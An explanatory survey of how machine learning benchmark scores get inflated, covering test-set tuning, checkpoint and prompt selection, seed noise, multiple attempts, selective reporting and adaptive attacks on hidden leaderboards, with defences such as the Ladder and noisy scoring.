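Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to disclose test-set tuning. The practice is common and often has little effect on scores, but authors have a reason to keep quiet because textbooks treat it as a cardinal sin and some people regard it as fraud. If authors could report it without disgrace, readers would know which results they can fairly compare. The experiments give this argument some support, since the rankings stayed almost the same when the models compared had been tuned in the same way.

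The case for disclosing test-set tuning seems stronger than the case for treating it as normal. On CIFAR-10.1 the test-tuned models were no better than the others, so a developer who already has a validation set gains only a higher score by tuning on the test set. A developer without one might gain a little by training on the examples that a validation set would have used. Readers also can't correct a score just by knowing that the model was tuned on the test set. They would need at least the size of the test set and the number of configurations tried, and preferably a score on data that wasn't used to choose the configuration.

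Some leaderboards exclude results tuned on the test set, even when the tuning is disclosed. MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, and awards medals by comparing the agents with the human entrants. According to *Pro² Agent* (2026), the official leaderboard leaves out submissions that used feedback from the test set. The rule is reasonable when entries come from rival teams and nobody can ensure that they all tuned equally hard.

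Good disclosure can be detailed enough for readers to judge the developers' decisions for themselves. The report on *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, gives the rule for choosing a checkpoint that its developers had set before their pilot runs, and discloses that no checkpoint met it. The best candidates had failed one item, in which a user falsely claimed that the model had earlier called itself Gemma (a Google model). The developers waived that item, chose step 700, and listed the waiver as one of five departures from their written plans.

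### What the experiment leaves out

Fregonara and colleagues point out that random search is a mild form of test-set tuning because it picks each configuration without looking at earlier scores. Thirty configurations is also a small number for a company to try. The experiment covers one search at a time, while on a popular benchmark many groups tune on the same questions for years and mostly publish their successes.

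The count of 30 also leaves out the choice of checkpoint, because each configuration produced only one final model. *GeNeX* (2026), a paper on overfitting to validation data, argues that the risk grows with the number of models multiplied by the number of checkpoints scored for each. Scoring ten checkpoints per configuration would turn the 30 candidates into 300. If the models were equally good and their errors independent, this would increase the expected excess by about 40%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because checkpoints from the same run are very similar.

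The largest model in the experiment had 142 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a modern chatbot's size. Every model was a classifier with a fixed set of answers.

### Choosing a checkpoint of a large language model

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on the large language models and benchmarks in today's leaderboards. The existing evidence consists of measurements of how much scores vary between checkpoints and one direct check on a narrow task.

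Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked at the last 30 checkpoints of language models with one billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the highest and lowest scores differed by 1.7 points. A developer who published the highest-scoring checkpoint instead of a typical one would gain a little under a point, and some of that gain might reflect a better model. On a test of 1,172 questions like this one, the scores of 30 equally good models with independent errors would typically span about six points, so late checkpoints evidently tend to miss the same questions. Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging over several checkpoints, which removes much of the noise.

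A difference between two models can be less stable than either model's score. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text helps. For one 500-million-parameter model, the extra training seemed to raise the score on BLiMP, a grammar test, by 2.93 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints, the effect was −0.28 points, and the extra training came out ahead at only two of the six. Nobody had picked the final checkpoint for its score, but someone who wanted a positive result could have. Averages over other tasks were much steadier. None of the 12 comparisons changed sign, and the single checkpoint differed from the checkpoint average by only 0.54 points.

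*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studies whether language models can report behaviours hidden in them. It reports each model's score on the same 100 prompts used to choose the checkpoint, and directly tests whether this inflated the score. The study split the prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The held-out scores matched the reported ones in every setting. This resembles the CIFAR-10 result, in that a checkpoint with a clear enough lead scores highest whichever prompts the developer uses. It is weak evidence about leaderboards, where developers choose between candidates with much closer scores.

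Language models may also differ from the CIFAR-10 case in a way that makes the gap larger. In the experiment with 36,000 models, the validation and test examples came from the same pool, but developers of language models often validate on one kind of question and report results on another. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. In one set of 12 tests, the checkpoint with the best validation reward never scored highest. If validation is such a poor guide, choosing on the test set will raise the score more, and part of the gain will be a real improvement on that kind of question rather than luck.

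AI agents that build machine learning models provide an extreme example. On MLE-bench, an agent produces many candidate solutions and must submit one. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. For comparison, *Pro² Agent* finished 5.3 points ahead of a rival, AIBuildAI-2. Luck explains only part of the gain from choosing by test score. Some of the validation scores were wrong, because the agents reported their own results, and bugs or favourable data splits could make a poor solution look good. Medals also depend on fixed thresholds, so a small gain in accuracy can turn into a medal.

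Hambardzumyan and colleagues hid the validation answers from the agents, scored every candidate on the same examples, and kept a separate set for the final choice. Their agent then kept improving as it searched for longer. They conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, had caused the "overfitting" in earlier work. Better validation therefore gives researchers much less reason to use the test set to choose between candidates.

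Some developers of language models already choose checkpoints on data separate from the test set. *AIPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, scored its own method and its competitors on held-out training data every 10 steps for 200 steps and kept the best checkpoint of each. It then tested them on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, which has only 30 problems a year, so choosing among 20 checkpoints on those problems would have been a serious mistake. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models understand implied meaning, generated a fresh set of examples just for choosing checkpoints.

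### Merged models

Model merging lets developers produce candidate models with very little compute. A developer combines the parameters of several trained models, for example by taking a weighted average, and gets a new model without further training. The weights in that average are hyperparameters, and *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization* (2025) treats choosing them as an ordinary search problem. Merged models became widespread on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, according to *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025).

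Automated searches can try many mixtures. One described in *Model Merging* (2026) ran 1,000 trials with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best mixtures and varies them. If a developer ran 1,000 trials on the 500-question test from the earlier examples, and every candidate had a true accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.8 with the others, the winner would be expected to score about 3 points above its true accuracy. Merges of the same parent models may be more correlated than that, which would reduce the excess, but an evolutionary search also uses earlier scores to choose new mixtures, which could increase it.

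It is unclear how often this happened on public leaderboards. *Model Merging* reports that merges from evolutionary searches were absent from them, probably because the searches needed more computing power than most hobbyists had. *MERGE³* (2025) has since made such searches feasible on an ordinary gaming computer, partly by using public records of which models answered which Open LLM Leaderboard questions correctly. Using these records could bring information about the test questions into the search, but that doesn't show that any particular score is too high. Checking this would require rescoring the merged models on questions that played no part in choosing the mixture, and no published study appears to have done so for a public leaderboard.

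## How much can the choice of prompt, seed, attempts and benchmarks add?

After a developer has trained a model and chosen a checkpoint, the score can still change a lot even though the parameters are fixed. The developer has to choose a prompt, the tools the model may use and a sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely next word. Most models answer partly at random, so the score also depends on the seed, the number that initializes the random choices. The developer also decides how many attempts the model gets at each question and which results to publish.

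In published measurements, these choices change scores by a fraction of a point to nearly 30 points. Not all of that is inflation. A lucky seed doesn't help users, but a better prompt or better tools can make a model more useful. The higher score then misleads only people who use the model differently or compare it with a rival whose developer put less effort into prompts and tools.

### The best of many prompts

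Zhang and colleagues measured how much a prompt search adds to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They ran two search programs (random search and DSPy) on the mathematics and law questions, using eleven open models and four computing budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. Each search used one small set of questions to produce a shortlist of prompts. The researchers then scored the shortlist on separate questions and compared the highest score with a reference value for the whole shortlist. They made the same comparison for SIREN, their proposed correction.

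| Questions and search | Best prompt minus reference | SIREN minus reference | Right verdicts, best prompt | Right verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 points | 0.0 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | −0.1 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +0.1 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | −0.2 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

A "right verdict" means the reported score correctly showed whether tuning beat the default prompt. Verdicts based on the best prompt's score were often wrong. On mathematics, for example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best prompt from one DSPy search, an apparent gain of 1.8 points, but the reference value was 19.3%, slightly below the default.

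SIREN works as follows:

1. Finish the search and freeze the shortlist. Nobody adds or rewrites a prompt after this point.
2. Take questions that the search never used and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights, so that better prompts count for more.
4. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with other random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

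Luck on the first half can raise a prompt's weight without raising its score on the second half. SIREN gets an error bar by reweighting the questions at random 2,000 times and recording how far the result moves, without running another search. In a simulation with 50 equally good prompts and 500 questions, the best score was 4.3 points too high on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time.

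The table makes best-prompt reporting look worse than it is, however, because of the weights in step 3. A prompt with score *s* gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. In the main experiments τ was 1 and the scores ran from 0 to 1, so the weights were almost equal. In a shortlist of two prompts that score 25% and 35%, the better one gets only 52.5% of the weight. The reference value uses the same weights, so it is close to the plain average of the shortlist. A developer who deploys the best prompt should expect to beat that average even on fresh questions.

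Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the difference and also compared each method with a target that matched its own rule. In that comparison, the average error of best-prompt reporting fell from 1.85 points to 0.22, and best-prompt reporting gave as many correct verdicts as SIREN (165 of 176). Most of the original gap therefore came from the reporting rule. The 0.22 is probably too low, because this check treats the questions in the experiment as if no others existed, so any luck the winning prompt had on them counts as real quality.

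Unseen questions better show how much of the gap was real. In two follow-up experiments with one model on law questions, the prompt the search picked scored 0.35 and 0.8 points higher on unseen questions than SIREN's weighted mixture. In the most similar setting of the main study, the best prompt averaged 1.5 points above the reference across the eleven models. This rough comparison suggests that some of the advantage was real and some was luck. The range of 1.0 to 3.1 points is best read as roughly the most that luck could have added in these searches.

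### Published prompts for embedding models

The prompts in that study came from the researchers' own searches, whereas *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) examined scores already on MTEB, a public leaderboard for embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers that software can use to find texts with similar meanings. Many of them take a short instruction along with the text, and MTEB lets whoever contributes a model choose the instruction.

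The researchers had three language models write instructions for each of 11 tasks, checked the instructions by hand and kept about 40 per task. They ran six embedding models with every instruction and compared the spread of scores with the published score. Most models' published scores tended to lie above the median of the spread, but on several tasks, including one on tweet sentiment, the published scores of the BGE models were near the bottom of the range.

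Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call the selective reporting of one favourable prompt "prompt hacking". They stress that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may report whichever prompt worked best during development. Developers also know what wording they used in training, so their prompt may well beat someone else's paraphrase without any search. Rescoring the prompts on fresh questions would help show whether a high-scoring prompt is better or was just lucky, but the study used only the benchmark's own tasks.

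Whichever explanation is right, the choice of prompt changed the rankings. When bge-large used its best prompt on each task and the other five models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Even bge-small, the last-placed model, came first when it used its best prompts and every rival used its worst. A company that runs all the models for its own announcement can choose its rivals' prompts, which a contributor to a public leaderboard can't do. All the tasks were in English, and the largest model had 0.6 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on bigger models is unknown.

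### Seed noise on a test with thirty questions

A developer can get a different score just by running the test again with the same prompt. This matters most on small tests. AIME, the mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 32% to 68%.

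That standard error combines two kinds of luck, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates. One comes from which questions are on the test and the other from which answers the model happens to give. If the test has *n* questions and the developer averages *K* runs, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

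Extra runs reduce only the second term. If a model always solves the same 15 problems and never the others, it scores 50% on every run, so repeating the test doesn't help, but a different year's problems could still give quite a different score. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem, all 9 points are seed noise.

Real models are somewhere in between. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, on AIME 2024 with ten seeds. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. The full standard error of a single run at that accuracy is about 8.3 points, so variation from the choice of questions must contribute about 6.7. Averaging ten runs reduces the total only to 6.9. Extra runs help more when two models are compared on the same questions, because the variation from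 the questions then partly cancels, and the variation between seeds makes up more of what remains.

If a developer ran this model with ten seeds and published the best run, the published score would average about 36%. That is 7.4 points too high, based on the multiplier of 1.54 for ten candidates. The whole gain is luck because every run uses the same model, whereas checkpoints can differ in quality. The published score would roughly match those of the two best models that other teams had built by training R1-Distill-1.5B further, which averaged 36.3% and 37.0% in the same tests.

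Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. They call this a standard deviation, but the larger figures look more like the gap between the best and worst runs. In their ten-seed results, models that scored above 20% on AIME 2024 had standard deviations of roughly 3 to 9 points.

Some published improvements disappeared when the team repeated the tests under uniform conditions, while others remained. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. In the repeated tests, the models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, statistically no better than the 28.7% of the model they were built from. By contrast, DeepScaleR, the model with 37.0%, was also clearly better on AIME 2025, and models trained on larger models' worked solutions improved on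 nearly every test.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also interpret smaller gains on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 as overfitting. That is plausible but hard to establish when each year's test has only 30 questions. FastCuRL's gain, for example, fell from 7.6 points to 4.7, a change that seed noise alone could easily produce.

They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. Later, *TGRL* (2026) averaged 16 answers per question and still found a typical standard deviation of 1 to 4 points on AIME and a similar 40-problem competition. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers and found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME. Its researchers sensibly treat differences of a point or less on 30 questions as noise. Theory predicts a similar standard deviation, since the single-run figure of 4.8 points divided by the square root of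 32 is 0.85.

### Larger tests are noisy too

Seed noise is smaller on a test with 500 questions, but so are the differences that people care about. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, using two temperatures and two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

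Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, although a model at that setting should always pick the most likely word. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and how they group requests, which occasionally changes which word is most likely. If an agent runs one different command early on, it may then go about the rest of the task completely differently. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which ran each combination of model and reasoning method 30 times, also found that the variation persisted at temperature zero. The ranges of scores overlapped so much that comparing single runs could reverse a ranking.

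Several of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Publishing the best of five such runs would add 1.7 points on average, which is more than at least seven of the 13 improvements to the top score on this benchmark during 2025. Honest developers also need many runs to show that a small improvement is real. Detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs, and a gain of one point about 36, according to a calculation in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) based on the same experiments.

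### One attempt or many

Repeated runs also let a developer change what counts as success. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right in one attempt. Under pass@8, a question counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports that one model scored 27.7% on AIME 2024 under pass@1 and 56.5% under pass@8.

If every question were equally hard, this model would have scored about 93% with eight attempts, because the chance of failing eight times in a row would be 0.723 to the eighth power, or 7%. The real gain was much smaller because the model hardly ever solves some of the questions. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The last figure is more useful to someone who needs a dependable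 assistant.

A user can benefit from pass@8 only if there is a way to pick out the right answer among the eight. A programmer may have automatic tests that do this. On a mathematics competition, the only way is to check the answer key, which a real user would not have.

Majority voting avoids this problem. The model answers each question many times, often 64, and only the most common answer is scored. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the vote will almost always be right, but it will usually be wrong if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. A user can get the higher accuracy this way with 64 times the computation. However, it is misleading to compare the score with a rival's score from a single attempt.

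When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart in which two Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, TechCrunch reported. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's score when it answers each question 64 times and its most common answer is counted. With one attempt each, both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts in the past, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

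Undisclosed majority voting doesn't appear to be common, at least on one popular benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, ran eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and compared the results with reported scores. It found no significant differences and no evidence of majority voting. Grok 4, for example, scored 87.0% in Epoch AI's test and 87.5% in xAI's.

The check could easily have missed a small inflation. Six of the seven scores that developers reported were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Only a gap of about four to six points would have counted as significant, because Epoch AI's standard errors include chance variation in which questions were chosen. Both sides used the same questions, so this variation should mostly cancel, and a test that accounted for the shared questions could detect smaller gaps.

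### The same model in a different setup

The largest score changes come from the evaluation setup. The table shows results from Bjarnason and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified and from Hochlehnert and colleagues for AIME 2024.

| Change in setup | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 1 | DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 20.4% | 31.4% |
| Temperature from 0 to 0.2 | Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.8% | 63.5% |
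| Scaffold from R2E-Gym to nano-agent | DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 31.4% |
| Scaffold from R2E-Gym to nano-agent | Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% | 63.5% |
| Test software from evalchemy to lighteval | S1.1-7B | AIME 2024 | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Test software from evalchemy to lighteval | R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 26.6% | 26.6% |

These changes affect some models far more than others, so they can easily alter a ranking. DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 are practically tied with the R2E-Gym scaffold, but Devstral-2 leads by 32 points with nano-agent. DeepSWE-preview had trained with R2E-Gym, so a comparison that used only that scaffold would have favoured that model, even though every model got the same tools. Hardware also affects scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one small model on five computer clusters, and its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points.

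Developers therefore have a good reason to use their own setups. A standard setup may suit a rival's model and hide much of what their own model can do, as R2E-Gym did for Devstral-2. Customers will also often use the model with the developer's own tools. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who want more standardisation, still advise choosing the temperature separately for each model and using the prompt format it was trained on.

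Choosing a temperature by its score on the benchmark is tuning on the test set. Zhang and colleagues tried 18 temperatures on a programming benchmark, and the best one scored about 2.6 points above their reference on sets of 64 tasks. Part of that gap comes from the reporting rule rather than luck, as with the prompts. A developer can avoid the problem by using questions outside the benchmark to choose the temperature.

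A custom setup can change which model looks best, even among leading models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz also reported that month that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than Astra. The gap between Astra's 100% and Fable's 79% therefore reflects the different setups as much as the different models. ARC Prize gave both of Astra's scores, so readers can see which setup produced each one.

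Readers often can't compare the coding scores that different companies report. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the announcements of four models that came out in the same week of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies reported 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores came from different setups, which the companies had only partly disclosed.

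Companies also copied one another's published scores into their comparison tables. Marie doesn't object to this in itself, because a rival's own score may be fairer than one from a new test with an unfamiliar or badly tuned setup. But the new model may get a fresh test with the latest tools and the highest reasoning setting, while its competitors appear with older or less favourable results.

Sometimes two companies published very different scores for the same model. On a benchmark called AutomationBench, Anthropic gave its own Opus 5 a score of 26.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%. Meta gave the same two models 50.3% and 46.7%. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead, but comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would reverse the order. According to Marie, the companies probably used different benchmark versions, tools, budgets or scoring rules.

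### The benchmarks that developers leave out

After testing, the developer still has to choose which results to announce. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that there are dozens of benchmarks to choose from.

Announcing only the benchmarks a model wins can make it appear better than an equally good model. Suppose two models are equally good on twelve benchmarks of 500 questions each, and the standard error of the difference between their scores on each benchmark is 2.05 points, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. The new model will win on about six of them by luck. If its developer announces only those six, the average lead will be about 1.6 points. Real differences between the models make the comparison even more one-sided, because the developer of a model that is better at mathematics and worse at law can announce only the mathematics scores.

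Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks in the main announcements for 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, was in fewer than half of the announcements. Readers of these announcements therefore couldn't use most of the benchmarks to compare models from different companies.

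Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. The releases included image, audio and video models, which need different tests, and many benchmarks were new. Baack and colleagues also left out technical reports and model cards (documents that describe a model in detail), so a result missing from the announcement may have been public elsewhere. Most importantly, they counted what companies highlighted, and studying what was withheld would require the companies' internal records.

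Outsiders can run the tests that developers leave out of their announcements. Hochlehnert and colleagues did so for OpenThinker2, a model for mathematical reasoning. It averaged 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.5% for its predecessor, OpenThinker. But on benchmarks that its announcement had not included, it did significantly worse than OpenThinker. On OlympiadBench, for instance, it scored 46.9%, compared with OpenThinker's 55.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues blame the way the developers selected their training data. It is unknown whether the developers had seen the weaker results or had never run those tests, but a customer who relied on the announcement would have been misled either way.

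It is unclear how typical this case is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the scores of many models on many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, then compared the scores this scale predicts with the actual ones. The predictions were fairly accurate on all but a handful of benchmarks. Scores that were heavily inflated on only a few benchmarks should fit the scale badly, so the accuracy of the predictions is weak evidence against very large distortions. But the method can only use published scores, and it would have trouble detecting inflation of a point or two, because models' real abilities also vary from one benchmark to the next.

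## How many submissions can a hidden test set withstand?

Developers can try many prompts, seeds and temperatures because they usually run the tests themselves. Benchmark organisers can prevent some of this by hiding the answers and scoring each submission themselves. But every score they return reveals something about the hidden answers. On a yes-or-no test, a contestant could submit a set of answers, change one of them and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right. With exact scores, 4,001 submissions would be enough to work out every answer on a 4,000-question test.

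Rounding the scores to a tenth of a point would make this trick much harder, because one answer out of 4,000 changes the score by only 0.025 points. Other attacks still work on rounded scores and need far fewer submissions.

### Models fixed in advance

The risk is easiest to calculate when a developer fixes all the models before seeing any test scores. For one model and *n* questions, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than ε:

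$$P(|\text{score} - \text{true accuracy}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With *k* models, the probability that at least one score is off by that much can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so the limit is *k* times as large. Setting it equal to δ, the risk of error the developer will accept, and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 for a hundred and 7.3 for a thousand. The bound holds for all the scores at once, so it also covers whichever model scores highest. It is conservative, since the usual 95% interval for one model with 70% accuracy extends only 2.8 points either way.

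The error grows slowly with the number of models. Keeping a thousand scores within two points of the truth takes about 13,200 questions, and doing the same for a million scores takes about 21,900. If developers always fixed their models in advance, a hidden test set of moderate size could serve a field for decades.

### How random guesses can score 60%

The bound no longer applies when developers use earlier scores to make later submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack that lets a contestant climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. A slightly stronger version works like this on a hidden test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions:

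1. Submit 400 sets of random answers. Most will score within about a point of 50%.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%, and reverse every answer in the sets that score below it. A set that was 49.2% right is now 50.8% right.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the 400 sets now give, and submit the result.

The final submission scores about 60%, but it would get only 50% of new questions right. After step 2, the sets are right 50.63% of the time on average. On each question, then, about 202.5 of the 400 sets should have the right answer, compared with 200 by pure chance. The actual number typically varies by about 10, so the right answer wins the vote about 60% of the time. In general, the expected score is

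$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Blum and Hardt's contestant discards the sets below 50% instead of reversing them, which gives a score of about 57%.

The table compares the attack with simply publishing the best of the random submissions.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
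| 100 | 52.0% | 55% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 79% | 50% |

Picking the best guess soon yields little further gain, whereas the majority vote keeps improving because it uses the information from every score. For 401 models fixed in advance, the bound would limit the error to 3.5 points. The attack produces a 10-point error even though only one of its submissions depends on earlier scores.

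Rounding to whole percentage points would not stop this attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it works as long as the published scores are accurate to within 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 points here. A second hidden test set exposes it. Kaggle shows scores on one part of its hidden data during a competition and bases the final ranking on the rest, where the attacker's answers would be 50% right. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the leaderboard never reported a score.

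An honest analyst can make much the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, combined the 500 best into a classifier and tested it on the held-out examples. It scored over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the same held-out examples to choose the attributes and to measure accuracy.

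### How large must the test set be?

The number of questions needed to keep every score accurate depends on how the organiser responds to submissions. The table leaves out constant factors and some logarithmic ones.

| What the organiser does | Questions needed for *k* submissions | Increase when *k* goes from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns exact scores for models fixed in advance | log *k* | 2 times |
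| Returns exact scores that developers use for later submissions | *k* | 100 times |
| Uses new questions for each submission | *k* log *k* | 200 times |
| Adds noise to every score | √*k* | 10 times |
| Uses a special method that allows *r* rounds of feedback | *r* log *k* | 2 times, if *r* stays the same |

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) shows that using new questions for each submission requires slightly more questions in total than reusing the same ones and reporting exact scores, even in the worst case for reuse. With new questions each time, each submission is tested on only a small share of the total, so ordinary sampling error is large.

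Adding noise works much better. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) proved that the required number of questions then grows only with about the square root of the number of submissions, so doubling the test set roughly quadruples the number of submissions it can withstand. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) kept this growth rate and reduced the number of questions needed for high accuracy.

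Suppose the organiser of the 4,000-question test adds random noise with a standard deviation of three points to each score. The attacker is looking for differences of less than a point, so the noise hides most of the information in each score. After 400 random submissions, the majority vote would get only about 52.6% of the hidden questions right. The attacker would need about 6,200 submissions to get back to 60%.

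The proofs use differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people's records in databases. A scoring method is differentially private if replacing any one test question barely changes the probability of any sequence of published scores. Developers then can't learn much about particular questions, whatever they do with the scores. This protection weakens as more scores are published, but only in proportion to the square root of their number.

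Noise also makes scores less useful to honest developers, who could hardly detect a two-point improvement when the noise is three points. Some methods can in theory answer far more queries, but they need an impractical amount of computation. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can accurately answer many more than *n*² adaptive queries.

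The method in the table's last row exploits the fact that some developers wait for many scores before responding. A submission may depend on scores from earlier rounds but not on scores from its own round. The majority-vote attack has only two rounds, so this method could withstand it even if the attacker made many more random submissions.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. It only needs to show each team's best result so far, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this easier task:

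1. The organiser scores each new submission privately.
2. If the score beats the team's published best by more than a fixed margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, the leaderboard keeps showing the old score, and the team learns only that its new submission was not a clear improvement.

With a margin of five points, a team's score can rise at most about 20 times, however often the team submits. A short list of which submissions succeeded and their published scores therefore contains everything the team has learned. Blum and Hardt count all the possible lists. Each list leads to a particular next submission, so without looking at the test data they can write down every submission the team might make, and then apply the bound for fixed models. The number of possible submissions is huge, but the bound grows only with its logarithm.

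At worst, the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of questions, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as many questions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to between five and six times by adding randomness. Halving ordinary sampling error takes four times as many.

The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be much use on a test of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, the formula in Blum and Hardt's proof shows only that the published best score will be within about 21 points of the true score, even with the most favourable margin. The majority-vote attack on exact scores produces an error of just 10 points after the same number of submissions. The Ladder has an advantage when the number of submissions is enormous. After a million, its error bound is still only about 26 points, while an attacker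 who sees exact scores could have learned all the answers long before.

The Ladder did much better in experiments than the guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, publishing a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the old best. They also adapted the attack to the Ladder by combining only the submissions that set a new record. The published score was still no further from the truth than expected for the best of that many random guesses. Each record makes the next one harder to reach, so the attacker sees only a few useful scores.

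They then reran a real Kaggle competition on judging photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed the places of only three of the top ten entries in the public ranking and two in the final one. Contestants had barely overfitted in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm there.

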